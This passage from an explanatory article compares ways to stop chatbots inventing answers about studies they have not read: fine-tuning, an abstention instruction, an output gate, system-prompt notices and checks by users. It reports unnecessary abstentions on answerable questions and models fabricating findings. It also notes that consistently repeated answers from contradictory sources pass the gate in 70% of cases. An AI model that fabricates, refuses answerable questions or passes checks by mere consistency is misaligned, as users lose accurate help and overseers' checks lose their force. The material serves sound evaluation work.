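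If the model had been taught the fact in question, the better answer in each pair stated it, and the worse one was outdated, invented, or an unnecessary abstention. If the question was about an unknown event, or an extremely specific detail of a known one, the better answer was an abstention and the worse one was invented. Abstention was the better answer in 40% of the pairs.

The researchers then asked 258 questions that the models should have declined to answer, such as what the exact temperature was during a hurricane the models had read about. The table shows how often the models declined after learning 542 facts.

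| Model | Before training | Trained only on the events | Trained on the events and general examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

With the general examples included, Gemma abstained on 21 more questions than before training and OLMo on 29 fewer. Llama improved by only six questions, which could easily be chance. The second column is more worrying, because Llama and OLMo became more likely to answer questions they should have declined, even though many of the training pairs taught them to abstain. Learning about an event may make a model more likely to answer questions about related events. If so, a model that has read last year's edition of a government report could be more likely to invent findings for this year's.

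The method also lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by between 0.7 and 3.6 percentage points. Generating the data for 542 facts took about 18 hours, and training took another eight on two high-end processors. This is fast enough for a few important events, but there will always be other studies the model has not read.

### Instructions and gates

An instruction to abstain costs much less than training. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, compared such an instruction with a gate, a separate program that decides whether to show the model's answer to the user. The gate calculates

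support deficit = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

where A measures how well three answers to the same question agree, P measures how similar the answer remains when the question is reworded, and C is the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. If the deficit is above 0.55, the gate replaces the answer with an abstention.

Hintsanen gave three OpenAI models 50 questions, ten of which they could answer from the supplied text. For the other 40, the text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory, or the prompt pressed the model to answer confidently. The table shows how often the models hallucinated.

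| Condition | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or gate | 50% | 38% | 30% |
| Instruction to abstain | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gate | 24% | 20% | 18% |
| Both | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The instruction worked better than the gate, and adding the gate to the instruction made almost no difference. The gate did worst when two sources contradicted each other. Both versions of GPT-4o usually chose one source and repeated its answer consistently, so the gate let the answer through in 70% of these cases. A chatbot that repeatedly gives an older AISI report's range for the July study could get past the gate in the same way.

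With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions. Hintsanen reports this as 10%, but with so few questions the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to above 40%. The gate declined none of the ten, but it needs several answers to each question instead of one, which adds time and cost.

In a second test, which comes closer to answering from memory, Hintsanen gave the models no text and asked them 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of general questions that often draw false answers. Hintsanen counted every answer as a hallucination. Without help, the models answered all 100 questions. With the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained every time, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62 of the 100. The gate blocked 98 to 100 answers from each model.

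That result makes the gate look better than it is. C is always zero when there is no text, so A and P must add up to at least 1.35 out of 2 for an answer to get through. The gate blocked nearly everything, even though a model may know the answers to some TruthfulQA questions. It would probably also block correct answers from memory about studies the model has read, but a tester would need control questions to find out.

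These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones don't always follow such an instruction. ChatGPT-5.1 never followed it in the test of changed German laws. Developers and testers should therefore try the exact instruction on the model and the kind of question they care about.

### A notice for one event

A developer can also put the missing information into the system prompt, as Anthropic did with its notice to Claude Opus 5 about the suspension of two other models. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduced the text. The notice gives the facts and instructs Claude to confirm the events if asked, not to deny that the suspension happened, and to look for newer information when it can search.

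The notice gives the model a basis for an answer and helps prevent a denial. Willison doesn't report measuring its effect, but the study of invented events gives a rough idea. When Zheng and colleagues put the new facts in the prompt instead of training the models on them, the models correctly answered about 91% of questions about a single fact.

Notices like Anthropic's are hard to scale to many studies. Anthropic's is about 140 words long. If governments published a thousand noteworthy studies a month, a notice of that length for each would add 140,000 words a month to the text that precedes every user's question. The developer would also have to find the studies, summarise them correctly and update the notices after every revision. A notice about AISI's July study could include the headline range and the trend, but a user might ask about a detail it omits, such as a footnote. Web search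 avoids most of this work by fetching a document only when somebody asks about it.

Notices make more sense for a few events that many users will ask about and that a model might otherwise deny. Anthropic wrote this one about its own products, so it already had the facts and could expect questions. An agency's new study will rarely get a notice.

### What a user can do

The most useful step is to give the chatbot the study. Zheng and colleagues tested a simple version of this by putting facts in the prompt. OLMo answered 94% of single-fact questions correctly when given the 32 most relevant facts, and 88% when given all 542. Llama answered 96% and 93% correctly. These results suggest that supplying the relevant pages of a long report works better than supplying all of it.

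Those facts were short sentences about invented events, which are much easier to read than a report full of tables and footnotes. Questions that required reasoning about an event's consequences were also much harder, and the models answered only about a third of them correctly with the facts in the prompt. The IMF's experiment with ChatGPT is another reason for caution.

A user who doesn't have the study can easily add "If you haven't read this study, say so" to the prompt. Hintsanen's results suggest that this kind of instruction can help a lot, though it doesn't work with every model.

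Asking "Have you read this study?" is less reliable. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* explains that conversation alone cannot show whether a model is genuinely introspecting or making up an account. The researchers instead inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into models' activity, and the models sometimes reported the concept.

That experiment tested whether a model could notice something active inside it at that moment, which is different from knowing whether a document was in its training data. Guo and colleagues' check of GPT-4o-mini's memory relied on the model's own reports, so it doesn't establish whether a document was in the training data either. A model's report that it hasn't read a study is a good reason to supply the study, but a report that it has is not a reason to trust the finding it gives.

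The user can also ask for the page number and the exact sentence that supports the answer, then search the study for that sentence. None of the experiments described here measured how much this helps users. The K2-Horizon developers did a similar check when making their training questions, using software to look for the answer or its supporting evidence in the original passage.

If the quoted sentence isn't in the study, the user should reject the answer. If it is, the chatbot may still have misread it or left out a caveat, so the user should read the surrounding paragraph too. An invented quotation that nobody checks can make a false finding look better supported. For a study as short as AISI's, the check takes a few minutes and gives the user the finding directly from AISI.
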